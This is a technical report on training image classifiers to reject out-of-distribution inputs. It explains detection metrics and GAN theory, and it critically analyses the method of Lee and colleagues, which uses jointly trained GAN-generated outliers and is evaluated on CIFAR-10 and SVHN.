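# Training Classifiers to Reject Unfamiliar Inputs with GAN-Generated Outliers

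## Out-of-distribution inputs, rejection scores and GANs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs of a kind that a model never learned to handle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a neural network that learned to classify road users from pictures of pedestrians, cars, trucks and cyclists. The network may label a picture of a deer as a car with high confidence. Nothing in the output indicates the mistake, so the vehicle has no cue to switch to a safe fallback mode.

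One remedy is to train the classifier on outliers as well, so that it gives them low confidence. But nobody can list in advance everything that a camera on a road might record. A generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that learns to produce artificial samples, can generate synthetic outliers instead. These are useful only if the training transfers, meaning that it improves the detection of real outliers.

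### Near and far outliers

In-distribution inputs come from the same source as the classifier's training data, while out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a source that the training data does not represent. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of nearly 40 detection methods, define a distribution as OOD relative to another if almost all of its probability lies where the other has almost none. A photograph of a car is therefore OOD for a classifier of animals, but in their usage a blurred photograph of a dog is not, because the classifier can still choose the correct label. The label matters because, as Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) explain in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, every prediction the classifier can make is wrong if the true label never occurred in training.

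Outliers vary in how much they differ from the training data. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. For a classifier trained on it, handwritten digits are a far case because they differ in subject and in low-level image statistics. A near case resembles the training data in everything except its class, such as a 7 shown to a classifier that learned only the digits 0 to 5 from the same collection of handwriting. *MultiOOD* (2024), a benchmark for data that combines several kinds of signal, builds its near cases by splitting the categories of one dataset and takes its far cases from other datasets. Researchers also study the split version under the name open-set recognition. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe it as training on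 K of a dataset's N classes and testing on all N.

Success on far cases can be misleading. Yang and colleagues point out that when familiar and OOD inputs come from separate datasets, a detector can tell them apart by features unrelated to class. For example, colour alone would separate most photographs from scanned digits. Yang and colleagues also prove that no real system can rule out OOD inputs that overlap heavily with its familiar ones.

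### Why softmax leaves no room for a deer

A neural classifier computes one number per class, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For K classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class i is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}.$$

Suppose a classifier gives three classes (car, truck, pedestrian) logits of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Subtracting 8 from every logit leaves −4, −7 and −8. This shrinks each exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the car still gets 93.6%. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so a picture that matches all three classes badly can get the same probabilities as a picture of an ordinary car.

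The denominator sums over only the known classes, so their probabilities always add up to 1, leaving no share for "none of these". *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), which proposed a replacement for softmax called OpenMax, argues that the probabilities of the known classes should not have to sum to 1 when unknown classes can appear. The exponential makes the problem worse by magnifying small differences between logits. Raising the car's logit from 4 to 5 increases its probability to 97.6%, and the three classes get one third each only if their logits are equal.

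*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion through conditional probability. It interprets the softmax output as the probability of a class given that the input is in-distribution. If a strange picture has a 0.1 chance of being in-distribution and a 0.09 chance of being an in-distribution car, the conditional probability of "car" is 0.09 divided by 0.1, or 90%, even though the picture is probably not in-distribution.

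### From a score to a rejection

The maximum softmax probability, which is the probability a classifier gives its top class, can still help to find outliers. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a detection score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top class got 91% on average, which makes the probability useless as a measure of certainty. But in a random pair of one digit and one noise image, the digit had the higher score 90% of the time. A detector needs only this ordering, so it can work even when the probabilities are badly inflated.

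The detector accepts an input if its score is at least a threshold δ and rejects it otherwise. With δ at 0.95, it would reject a deer classified as a car with 93.6% probability, but also every real car that scored below 0.95. A higher threshold catches more outliers but causes more false rejections, and the right balance depends on the application. The maximum softmax probability is a post hoc score because it comes from an already trained network and doesn't change the weights. Training on synthetic outliers happens earlier and changes the network so that such scores better separate familiar inputs from outliers.

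### Measuring detection

Suppose a test contains 20 in-distribution images and 4 OOD images, and a detector ranks them from most to least confident. The OOD images rank 9th, 18th, 22nd and 24th.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. Here 95% means 19 images. Two of the four OOD images rank above the nineteenth in-distribution image, so FPR95 is 50%. Some studies instead report the true negative rate (TNR) at 95% true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of OOD inputs rejected at the same threshold, or 100% minus FPR95. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) reports this measure, and Nitsch's group later extended its GAN method.

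Current papers define FPR95 in two ways. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the definition above. *MorphSNN* (2026) defines it as the share of in-distribution inputs that a detector rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the example, that threshold has to catch all four OOD images and also rejects 12 of the 20 in-distribution images, so the same ranking has an FPR95 of 60%. The rest of this report uses the first definition unless a source defines FPR95 otherwise.

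AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution input gets a higher confidence score than a random OOD input. The 20 in-distribution images and 4 OOD images form 80 pairs. The in-distribution image ranks higher in 8 + 16 + 19 + 20 = 63 of them, so the AUROC is 78.8%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

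AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, requires one group to count as positive. Precision is the share of selected inputs that are positive, and recall is the share of all positives that are selected. For AUPR-out, the OOD images are positive and selection starts from the bottom of the ranking. The four OOD images are at positions 1, 3, 7 and 16, where precision is 1/1, 2/3, 3/7 and 4/16. Their average, 58.6%, is a standard estimate of the area. For AUPR-in, the in-distribution images are positive and selection starts from the top, which gives 94.8%.

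Detection accuracy is the share of correct decisions at the best possible threshold. Lee and colleagues calculate it as if in-distribution and OOD inputs were equally common. In the example, the best threshold falls just below the score of the sixteenth in-distribution image. It accepts 80% of the in-distribution images and rejects 75% of the OOD ones, so the detection accuracy is 77.5%.

Adding four exact copies of each OOD image gives the test 20 images of each kind, without changing the detector or its scores.

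| Measure | 20 in-distribution, 4 OOD | 20 in-distribution, 20 OOD |
|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 50% | 50% |
| AUROC | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| AUPR-in | 94.8% | 80.9% |
| AUPR-out | 58.6% | 83.1% |
| Detection accuracy, groups weighted equally | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Accuracy by raw count, best threshold | 87.5% | 77.5% |
| Accuracy by raw count, accepting everything | 83.3% | 50% |

AUPR-in falls by 14 points and AUPR-out rises by more than 24 only because the mix of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs changes. A random detector's AUPR also changes with the mix, since it roughly equals the share of positives in the test. Raw accuracy is an even worse measure, because a detector that accepts every input is right 83.3% of the time in the first test.

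Published results show this effect. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their digit classifier on equal numbers of digits and images from notMNIST, a set of typeface characters, and found an AUROC of 85% and an AUPR-in of 86%. On a pool of several outlier sets, with about four OOD images to every digit, AUROC was higher, at 91%, but AUPR-in was lower, at 76%.

*What Information Matters?* (2026) recommends AUPR for imbalanced tests because AUROC can look too optimistic when OOD inputs are rare. In the 20-and-4 test, for example, AUROC is near 79% but AUPR-out is below 60%, because false alarms make up much of what the detector flags. But an AUPR figure applies only to the mix of in-distribution and OOD inputs in its own test, so it is hard to compare across tests and a poor guide to performance on a road where outliers are far rarer than in any benchmark.

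AUROC also gives a rough measure of how much harder near outliers are to detect than far ones. Zhang and colleagues applied maximum softmax probability to a classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and found an AUROC of 85.2% on far outliers and 76.0% on near ones. However, they had sorted these outlier sets into near and far partly by how hard they were to detect. For CIFAR-10, where they sorted by image content, the gap was small, at 90.7% on far outliers and 88.0% on near ones. For CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, near outliers were slightly easier to detect, with an AUROC of 80.3% compared with 77.8% on far ones.

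### How a GAN learns

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN as a contest between two networks. The generator G turns a vector of random noise z into a sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample, real or generated, and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the sample is real. Both networks train on the same quantity, in opposite directions:

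$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The first term is high when D outputs values near 1 for real data, and the second is high when D outputs values near 0 for generated samples. Training D raises the sum, and training G lowers it. G affects only the second term, which it lowers by producing samples that D classifies as real.

In practice the two networks take turns:

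1. Draw a batch of noise vectors and a batch of real examples, and adjust D's weights a small step in the direction that raises the objective.
2. Draw fresh noise, and adjust G's weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.
3. Repeat.

Goodfellow's group used one discriminator step for each generator step. They noted that early in training, generated samples are so poor that D rejects them with near certainty, so the second term is nearly flat and G has little to learn from. They therefore trained G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same end point and a stronger gradient early on.

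The end point follows from a short calculation. For a fixed generator whose samples have density $p_g$, the best discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}.$$

For example, where real data is three times as dense as generated data, D* is 0.75. Substituting D* into the objective gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a measure of difference that is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best when $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$, and the discriminator then outputs one half everywhere.

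The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, conditions that real GANs don't meet. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the alternating updates as practical methods rather than exact solvers of the game. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator trained too far ahead of its discriminator can collapse, mapping many noise vectors to the same output.

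The theorem implies that an ideal GAN generates more in-distribution data, so its samples cannot serve as outliers. A classifier trained to be unsure about them would lose confidence on the inputs it should recognise. Generating outliers therefore requires a different objective, such as the one by Lee and colleagues, which also rewards the generator for samples the classifier is unsure about.

### Three meanings of "no outlier set"

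Methods in this field are often described as needing no OOD data. This may refer to training the network's weights, choosing the method's settings, or setting the rejection threshold, and a method that needs no real outliers at one of these stages can still use them at another.

The GAN method of Lee and colleagues trains its weights without real outliers. But for each OOD dataset in their tests, they drew 1,000 images to choose the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of the penalty for confident answers on outliers. Each test therefore used settings chosen for that kind of outlier, an advantage a deployed system would not have.

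Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned several leading detectors on different outlier sets and found that performance varied enough to change the detectors' ranking. Zhang and colleagues tune on outlier classes that do not occur in the test set. This keeps test information from leaking into the tuning, but it still requires outliers.

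Some researchers choose settings without any real outliers:

- Hsu and colleagues worked on ODIN, a detector that slightly perturbs each input before scoring it. The original method searched 21 perturbation sizes with the help of each OOD dataset. They try six, and keep the one that gives in-distribution validation images the highest scores.
- *Catalyst* (2026) makes a stand-in outlier set by adding random noise to in-distribution images.
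- Mondal and colleagues hide a few training classes at random, train a fresh network on the rest and treat the hidden classes as OOD. They repeat this with different hidden classes and keep the settings that work best on average. This beat noise images and adversarially altered images for detectors with many parameters, and roughly matched them for simpler ones.

The hidden classes are near outliers by construction. Mondal's group hypothesizes that settings tuned on them will also suit far outliers. This is plausible, but the CIFAR-100 result above is a reason not to assume it.

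The threshold is the easiest of the three to set without outliers. Setting a cut-off that accepts 95% of in-distribution validation images takes only those images. *Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection* (2026), which distinguishes authentic prints from counterfeits, sets its threshold from the mean and standard deviation of scores on authentic samples. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) instead picks a threshold that correctly classifies a large share of the OOD test data, such as 95%, which is impossible without the outliers. Detection accuracy also depends on them, since finding the best threshold takes scores from both groups. Nitsch and colleagues train without OOD data and describe their threshold as "empirically determined". In their illustrated examples, it is the threshold that best separates the test scores of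 in-distribution data from those of real outliers.

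## Training a generator to produce low-confidence samples near the data

Lee and colleagues (ICLR 2018) trained a GAN to produce outliers by adding a term for the classifier's uncertainty to the generator's loss. The loss falls when the classifier's prediction on a sample has low confidence, and rises when the discriminator can easily tell the sample from real data. Together, the two terms should place samples just outside the region where training data is dense. They also train the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on the generated samples.

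### The confidence loss

The classifier's half of the method works with any supply of outliers, real or synthetic. It minimises the confidence loss,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_{\text{in}}}[-\log P_\theta(y|x)] + \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{out}}}[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot|x))],$$

where θ stands for the classifier's weights, U is the uniform distribution over the K classes, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The expectation over $P_{\text{in}}$ is ordinary cross-entropy on labelled training data. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero only when the two are equal. For a prediction P with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$,

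$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P) = -\ln K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln p_i.$$

Apart from the constant −ln K, this is the cross-entropy for a label that gives every class a share of 1/K. An outlier therefore works like one more training image whose label is spread evenly over all the classes. The network keeps its K outputs, and the detector still compares the maximum softmax probability with a threshold. (Lee's group also tried a reject class, which did worse on kinds of outlier missing from training.)

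KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, here the uniform distribution U and the prediction P. KL(U‖P) has no upper limit, because ln p goes to minus infinity as any class probability p approaches zero. Swapping the distributions gives KL(P‖U), which equals ln K minus the entropy of the prediction, where K is the number of classes. Entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, can't fall below zero, so KL(P‖U) can't exceed ln K, or about 1.10 for three classes.

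| Prediction over three classes | KL(U‖P), in nats | KL(P‖U), in nats |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| (0.9998, 0.0001, 0.0001) | 5.04 | 1.10 |

The two penalties are almost the same for a mildly confident prediction, but they differ a lot for a very confident one, and their gradients differ even more. The gradient of KL(U‖P) with respect to the top class's logit is that class's probability minus 1/K, which is 0.65 for the prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and 0.67 for the more confident prediction below it in the table. The corresponding gradients for KL(P‖U) are 0.09 and 0.002. A classifier that is nearly certain about an outlier would therefore learn almost nothing from KL(P‖U), while KL(U‖P), which Lee's group chose, gives a gradient close to its maximum.

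*Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) had already added both penalties to the loss on labelled training examples to reduce overfitting. KL(U‖P) corresponds to an older technique called label smoothing, and KL(P‖U) to the "confidence penalty" that the paper proposes. On CIFAR-10, the network's error fell slightly, from 7.04% to 6.89% with label smoothing and 6.77% with the confidence penalty. So a modest pull towards uniform predictions need not reduce accuracy, even when it is applied to the images that the network has to recognise. The confidence loss applies this pull only to outliers.

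### Why the outliers should lie near the data

There are far too many possible outliers to sample evenly, so Lee and colleagues asked where a limited number would help most. They drew two classes of points on a plane, each from its own Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution), and treated the square from −50 to 50 on both axes as the space of all possible inputs. The classifier was a small network with two hidden layers of 500 units. They trained it on the confidence loss twice, each time with 100 outliers. In one run the outliers came from the whole square, and in the other from a smaller square from −20 to 20.

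The classifier trained with outliers from the large square stayed confident in sizeable areas near the data that contained no points of either class. The one trained with outliers from the small square was confident only where the labelled points lay. It gave both classes about equal probability everywhere else, including the outer region, which contained no training outliers.

Part of the difference comes from density. The large square has an area of 10,000, or one outlier for every 100 units of area, while the small square has an area of 1,600, or one for every 16. Matching that density over the large square would take 625 outliers, and Lee's group expected that enough extra points would make the two results alike. But the required number grows quickly with the number of dimensions, and an image has thousands. The large square is 2.5 times as wide as the small one, so in ten dimensions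 the same density would take 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500, times as many points.

Density doesn't explain why uncertainty spread to the outer region. The group says only that the effect of the boundary "might propagate" to the rest of the space, and the evidence is one pair of plots from one small network. The experimenters also scattered the 100 points on all sides of the data, which a trained generator isn't guaranteed to do.

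Lee and colleagues also cite an image experiment as support for using outliers close to the training data. They trained a small classifier on SVHN, a set of house-number digits cropped from street photographs, with different sets of outliers in the confidence loss. Photographs of objects or scenes improved the detection of CIFAR-10 images more than random noise did. However, CIFAR-10 also consists of photographs, so the experiment can't show whether the training outliers helped because they resembled the digits or because they resembled the test outliers.

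### The altered GAN loss

To produce nearby outliers without collecting any, the method adds the uniformity penalty to the GAN objective:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_G}[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot|x))] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{in}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_G}[\log(1 - D(x))].$$

$P_G$ is the distribution of generated samples, and the classifier's weights θ stay fixed for the moment. For example, a classifier of cars, trucks and pedestrians might already assign nearly equal probabilities to the three classes when given a meaningless image. If the generator produces a perfect picture of a car, the discriminator cannot distinguish it from real data, but the classifier's prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) incurs a penalty of 1.98β. An image of pure noise incurs almost no penalty, but the discriminator easily identifies it as generated. A vehicle-like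 shape that belongs to no particular class should incur a fairly low penalty and be fairly hard for the discriminator to distinguish from real data.

The penalty is a simple substitute for a model of the training data's density. Lee and colleagues justify it with the approximation $P_{\text{in}}(x) \approx \exp(\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot|x)))$, which treats confident predictions as a sign of dense data. This holds only if the classifier already has low confidence wherever data is rare, which is what the training is meant to achieve. If a classifier mistakes deer for cars with high confidence, the approximation assigns deer a high density and the penalty drives the generator away from pictures of deer, so the classifier isn't trained to correct one of its worst errors.

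A year earlier, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, had deliberately trained a generator not to match the data. They were studying semi-supervised classification, in which only a few of the training images have labels. Their discriminator doubles as the classifier and has K+1 outputs, one for each of the K classes and one for generated samples. They proved that if the generator matches the data perfectly, a discriminator of unlimited capacity can satisfy the (K+1)-class objective and still make every mistake it would have made with the labelled images alone.

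A generator helps the classifier when its samples fill the gaps between the classes. The proof works in feature space, where the network represents each image as a vector and computes each class's logit as a linear function of that vector. The logit of the extra output is fixed at zero. Training makes at least one class logit positive on every real image and all class logits negative on every generated one. Suppose the network misclassifies a point deep inside the car region as a truck. The truck logit is then positive there, as it is at any labelled truck. Because the logit is linear, it must stay positive along the straight line between the two points. But that line crosses the gap between the classes, where training on the generated samples has pushed the truck logit to zero or below. This contradiction rules out the misclassification. The proof requires samples throughout the gap, because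 the truck logit could remain positive along an uncovered stretch.

Dai and colleagues therefore trained their generator with a separate term for each requirement. The first penalised samples in high-density regions, using PixelCNN++, a network that estimates the probability of an image. The second kept samples near the data by matching the average features of generated and real images. The third raised the entropy of the generated samples so that they would spread out instead of clustering. Lee's group replaced the density model with the classifier, because a density model takes a lot of computation to train and may not be available. They relied on the ordinary GAN terms to keep samples near the data, and their main objective has no term for spread.

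The earlier experiments give some idea of how much that omission might matter. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, Dai's group got an error of 6.83% with feature matching alone. Adding a term that spreads the samples reduced it to 4.63%, and a further term that made the classifier more decisive on unlabelled images reduced it to 4.25%. Adding the density penalty then lowered it only to 4.19%. The penalty did help on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where feature matching alone produced realistic digits. There it reduced the average number of test errors from 85.0 to 79.5. These are classification errors, and the study did not test OOD detection.

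### Training all three networks together

The altered GAN needs a classifier that is unsure off the data, and such a classifier needs outliers from the GAN. Lee and colleagues resolve this by training everything at once on a joint objective:

$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}[-\log P_\theta(y|x)] + \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{P_G}[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot|x))] + \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{P_G}[\log(1 - D(x))].$$

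Each round of training consists of three updates on small batches:

1. **Discriminator.** Draw noise vectors z and real images x, and adjust D to raise log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))). This is the same step as in an ordinary GAN.
2. **Generator.** Draw fresh noise, and adjust G to lower log(1 − D(G(z))) + β KL(U‖P_θ(·|G(z))).
3. **Classifier.** Draw fresh noise and labelled training images, and adjust θ to lower −log P_θ(y|x) + β KL(U‖P_θ(·|G(z))).

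After training, the generator and discriminator are no longer needed. The classifier runs at its usual speed and uses the maximum softmax probability as its score.

The generator and the classifier are both trained to reduce the uniformity penalty, the generator by moving its samples and the classifier by changing its predictions. Only the discriminator is trained against the generator. Once the classifier's predictions are nearly uniform in the region where the samples lie, the penalty there is close to zero and no longer pushes the generator to produce samples elsewhere.

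The method's training is unstable, like that of other GANs. Lee's group states that the procedure is guaranteed to converge because every round lowers the objective. The guarantee doesn't follow, since one of the three updates, the discriminator's, raises the objective.

### An idealised calculation

The calculation in this subsection is this report's own and estimates how many outliers the altered loss should produce, and where. Suppose that the discriminator is always optimal and the classifier is fixed. Suppose also that a share q of the generated samples lies off the data, and that the rest has exactly the same distribution as the data. The uniformity penalty is taken to be c for every sample on the data and 0 for every sample off it.

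With an optimal discriminator, the GAN terms equal −ln 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between data and samples, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed. The constant has no effect on the generator, which therefore minimises

$$2 \cdot \mathrm{JSD} + \beta c (1 - q), \quad \text{where} \quad 2 \cdot \mathrm{JSD} = 2\ln 2 - (2-q)\ln(2-q) + (1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

The derivative with respect to q is ln((2 − q)/(1 − q)) − βc. The logarithm starts at ln 2 when q = 0 and increases from there. If βc is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, moving samples off the data never pays and q = 0. Otherwise the minimum lies at

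$$q = \frac{e^{\beta c} - 2}{e^{\beta c} - 1}.$$

For the prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), c is 1.98, and the share of outliers depends on β as follows:

| β | Share of generated samples off the data |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.98 |

Below a β of about 0.35, the altered GAN behaves exactly like an ordinary one and produces no outliers. Lee's group searched values of β from 0 to 2, over which the GAN goes from producing no outliers to producing almost only outliers. The direction of the KL divergence also affects how many outliers it produces. With KL(P‖U), c could not exceed ln 3 for three classes, so at β = 1 at most half of the samples would fall outside the data.

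The formula includes the share q but not the location of the outliers, because the JSD treats all samples off the data the same way. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved a related result for data and samples that lie on separate thin surfaces. The JSD then takes its maximum value, ln 2, however close together the surfaces are. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, illustrate this with two parallel line segments, where the JSD is ln 2 at every distance above zero and falls to zero only when the segments coincide. They propose using the earth mover's distance instead, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example, it equals the gap between the segments.

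The ideal objective doesn't force the generated outliers to be close to the data. Lee's group argues that the GAN terms must be high for samples far from the boundary, but with an optimal discriminator they are just as high for samples right next to it. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) describes β as controlling how close the outliers are to the data, but in the ideal case β affects only how many outliers there are.

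The objective doesn't require the outliers to surround the data, so they could all sit in one small region on one side of it without increasing the loss. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes more generally that the standard GAN generator update has no entropy term, the part of an objective that keeps samples spread out. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) reports that samples from a jointly trained generator failed to follow the whole boundary of even a two-dimensional dataset.

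Joint training adds another difficulty because the classifier adapts to the generator. Suppose the generator copies the data perfectly. The classifier then has two conflicting targets for the same images, the correct label and the uniform distribution, and its best compromise gives the correct class a probability of (1 + β/K)/(1 + β). With ten classes and β = 1, this probability is 55%. The penalty c is then 0.45, below the threshold of 0.69, so moving samples away from the data would not reduce the generator's loss. The same holds for every β in the range that Lee's group searched. The ideal joint game can therefore settle in a state where the generator produces no outliers and the only effect on the classifier is strong label smoothing.

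Real training is less extreme because the discriminator is never optimal. A network trained for a limited number of steps tends to change its output gradually between real data and obvious fakes, and this slope can move distant samples toward the data. But the effect depends on the discriminator staying imperfect, since Arjovsky and Bottou proved that the gradient reaching the generator through log(1 − D) shrinks toward zero as the discriminator approaches a perfect one. They also froze a generator after 1, 10 and 25 rounds of training and trained a new discriminator against it each time. The new discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generated images looked good. Whether boundary samples appear therefore depends partly on how long and how fast each network trains, which the objective doesn't specify.

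Lee and colleagues show samples near the boundary in a two-dimensional example. An ordinary GAN's samples covered the dense parts of a mixture of two Gaussians, while the altered GAN's samples, with β = 1, fell around the edges. However, the classifier had already been trained to give low-confidence predictions for points scattered over a surrounding box. The plots therefore show that the altered loss can find a boundary the classifier has already learned, which is easier than finding it during joint training. They repeated the demonstration on handwritten digits, using a classifier pretrained with random noise as outliers. The altered GAN's images looked less like digits than the ordinary GAN's, but some still resembled new digits.

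### Results on small images

The main experiments used VGG-13, a 13-layer convolutional network, trained on either CIFAR-10 or SVHN. The test outliers came from whichever of the two was not used for training, and from TinyImageNet (photographs of 200 object classes) and LSUN (photographs of ten kinds of scene). These results date from the first years of research on the problem and cover only small images, 32 by 32 pixels.

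The table gives the true negative rate (TNR) at a 95% true positive rate, where higher is better and random guessing would score 5%. "Real outliers" means training with the confidence loss, using SVHN images as outliers for the CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-10 images as outliers for the SVHN classifier.

| Training data | Test outliers | Cross-entropy only | GAN, joint training | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
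| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7% | 25.4% | 99.8% (same kind in training) |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6% | 35.0% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0% | 39.1% | 10.5% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 90.1% | 99.9% (same kind in training) |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3% | 98.9% | 100.0% |

Joint training improved detection in all six cases, even though no real outliers were used to train the weights. This is evidence that training on generated samples transfers to real outliers, though the researchers tuned the settings on images from each test outlier set. The benefit varied widely. The SVHN classifier went from missing about half of the outliers to missing between 1% and 10%, while the CIFAR-10 classifier still accepted three out of four house numbers and about three out of five LSUN scenes. One plausible reason is that SVHN's house numbers look much alike,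 so most other images lie clearly outside the training data, whereas CIFAR-10's ten classes already span a wide variety of photographs.

Training a classifier to reject one kind of real outlier may not help it reject another. When trained with SVHN images of house numbers as outliers, the CIFAR-10 classifier rejected nearly every house number in the test. But it rejected only 9.9% of TinyImageNet images, compared with 13.6% without outlier training. It had learned to recognise house numbers, which didn't help it reject photographs of unfamiliar objects. Training with GAN samples instead led it to reject far fewer house numbers but more of everything else.

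In the opposite direction, an SVHN classifier trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers rejected all the TinyImageNet and LSUN images, slightly more than the jointly trained classifier did. Joint training outperformed ordinary cross-entropy training in all cases, but it did not outperform training with real outliers when SVHN was the training data, although Lee and colleagues state on their conference poster that their method outperforms all baselines in all cases.

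TNR is safer to rely on than AUROC in this study. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier tested on SVHN has a reported AUROC of 46.6%, which is worse than random guessing, but a detection accuracy of 66.6%. Both figures can be correct only if many SVHN house numbers got higher scores than most of the CIFAR-10 photographs. AlexNet, an older network, had an AUROC of 71.0% on the same task.

### What the ordinary GAN and the pull-away term add

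To test whether the GAN's altered loss matters, Lee and colleagues also trained classifiers on the confidence loss with samples from an ordinary GAN. These samples often but not always improved detection, and the altered GAN did better in every comparison. Samples from a perfect GAN would be no use here. Their explanation for the improvement is that a real GAN copies the data imperfectly, so a few of its samples land near the low-density boundary by accident. They published the comparison as a bar chart without printed values.

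The two GANs differed in how they were trained as well as in the uniformity penalty. The ordinary GAN finished training beforehand and then stayed fixed, whereas the altered GAN kept training alongside the classifier. Some of the altered GAN's advantage could therefore come from a changing supply of samples rather than from the penalty. Training an ordinary GAN alongside the classifier would have separated the two effects.

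Lee's group also tried to spread the samples out with the pull-away term, which comes from *Energy-based Generative Adversarial Network* (2016) and had been used by Dai's group. The term is the average squared cosine of the angle between each pair of samples in a batch, treated as vectors. A pair pointing in the same direction contributes 1 and a pair at right angles contributes 0, so minimising the term pushes the samples to point in different directions. Lee's group applies it to the generated images themselves, whereas the 2016 paper and Dai's group apply it to features inside a network.

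| Training data | Test outliers | TNR without pull-away term | TNR with pull-away term |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 25.4% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 35.0% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 39.1% | 49.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 92.3% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 98.9% | 100.0% |

The pull-away term helped in five of six cases. In the sixth, it cancelled the whole benefit of the GAN, leaving the result at 13.2%, slightly below the 13.7% from ordinary training. Lee's group called the gains relatively marginal or controversial and kept the term as an option. The ten-point gains on TinyImageNet and LSUN are not small, but the study reports no error bars, so it is hard to know how much of any change is due to chance. Another reason to expect uneven results is that the term compares generated samples only with one another, so it can make them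 more varied without making them surround the training data.

### Effects on familiar images

Training the classifier to be unsure about generated samples hardly changed its accuracy, although it could have made classification worse, particularly if some samples looked like real data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 80.1% with cross-entropy, 80.3% with samples from the ordinary GAN and 81.4% with joint training. On SVHN, the figures were 93.8%, 94.1% and 93.8%.

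Joint training also made confidence on familiar images somewhat more accurate. Lee and colleagues found that the expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right, fell from 18.5% to 14.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.3% to 5.1% on SVHN. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the logits by a constant before softmax, reduced the CIFAR-10 error further on its own, to 7.1%. Combining it with joint training reduced the error to 6.2%.

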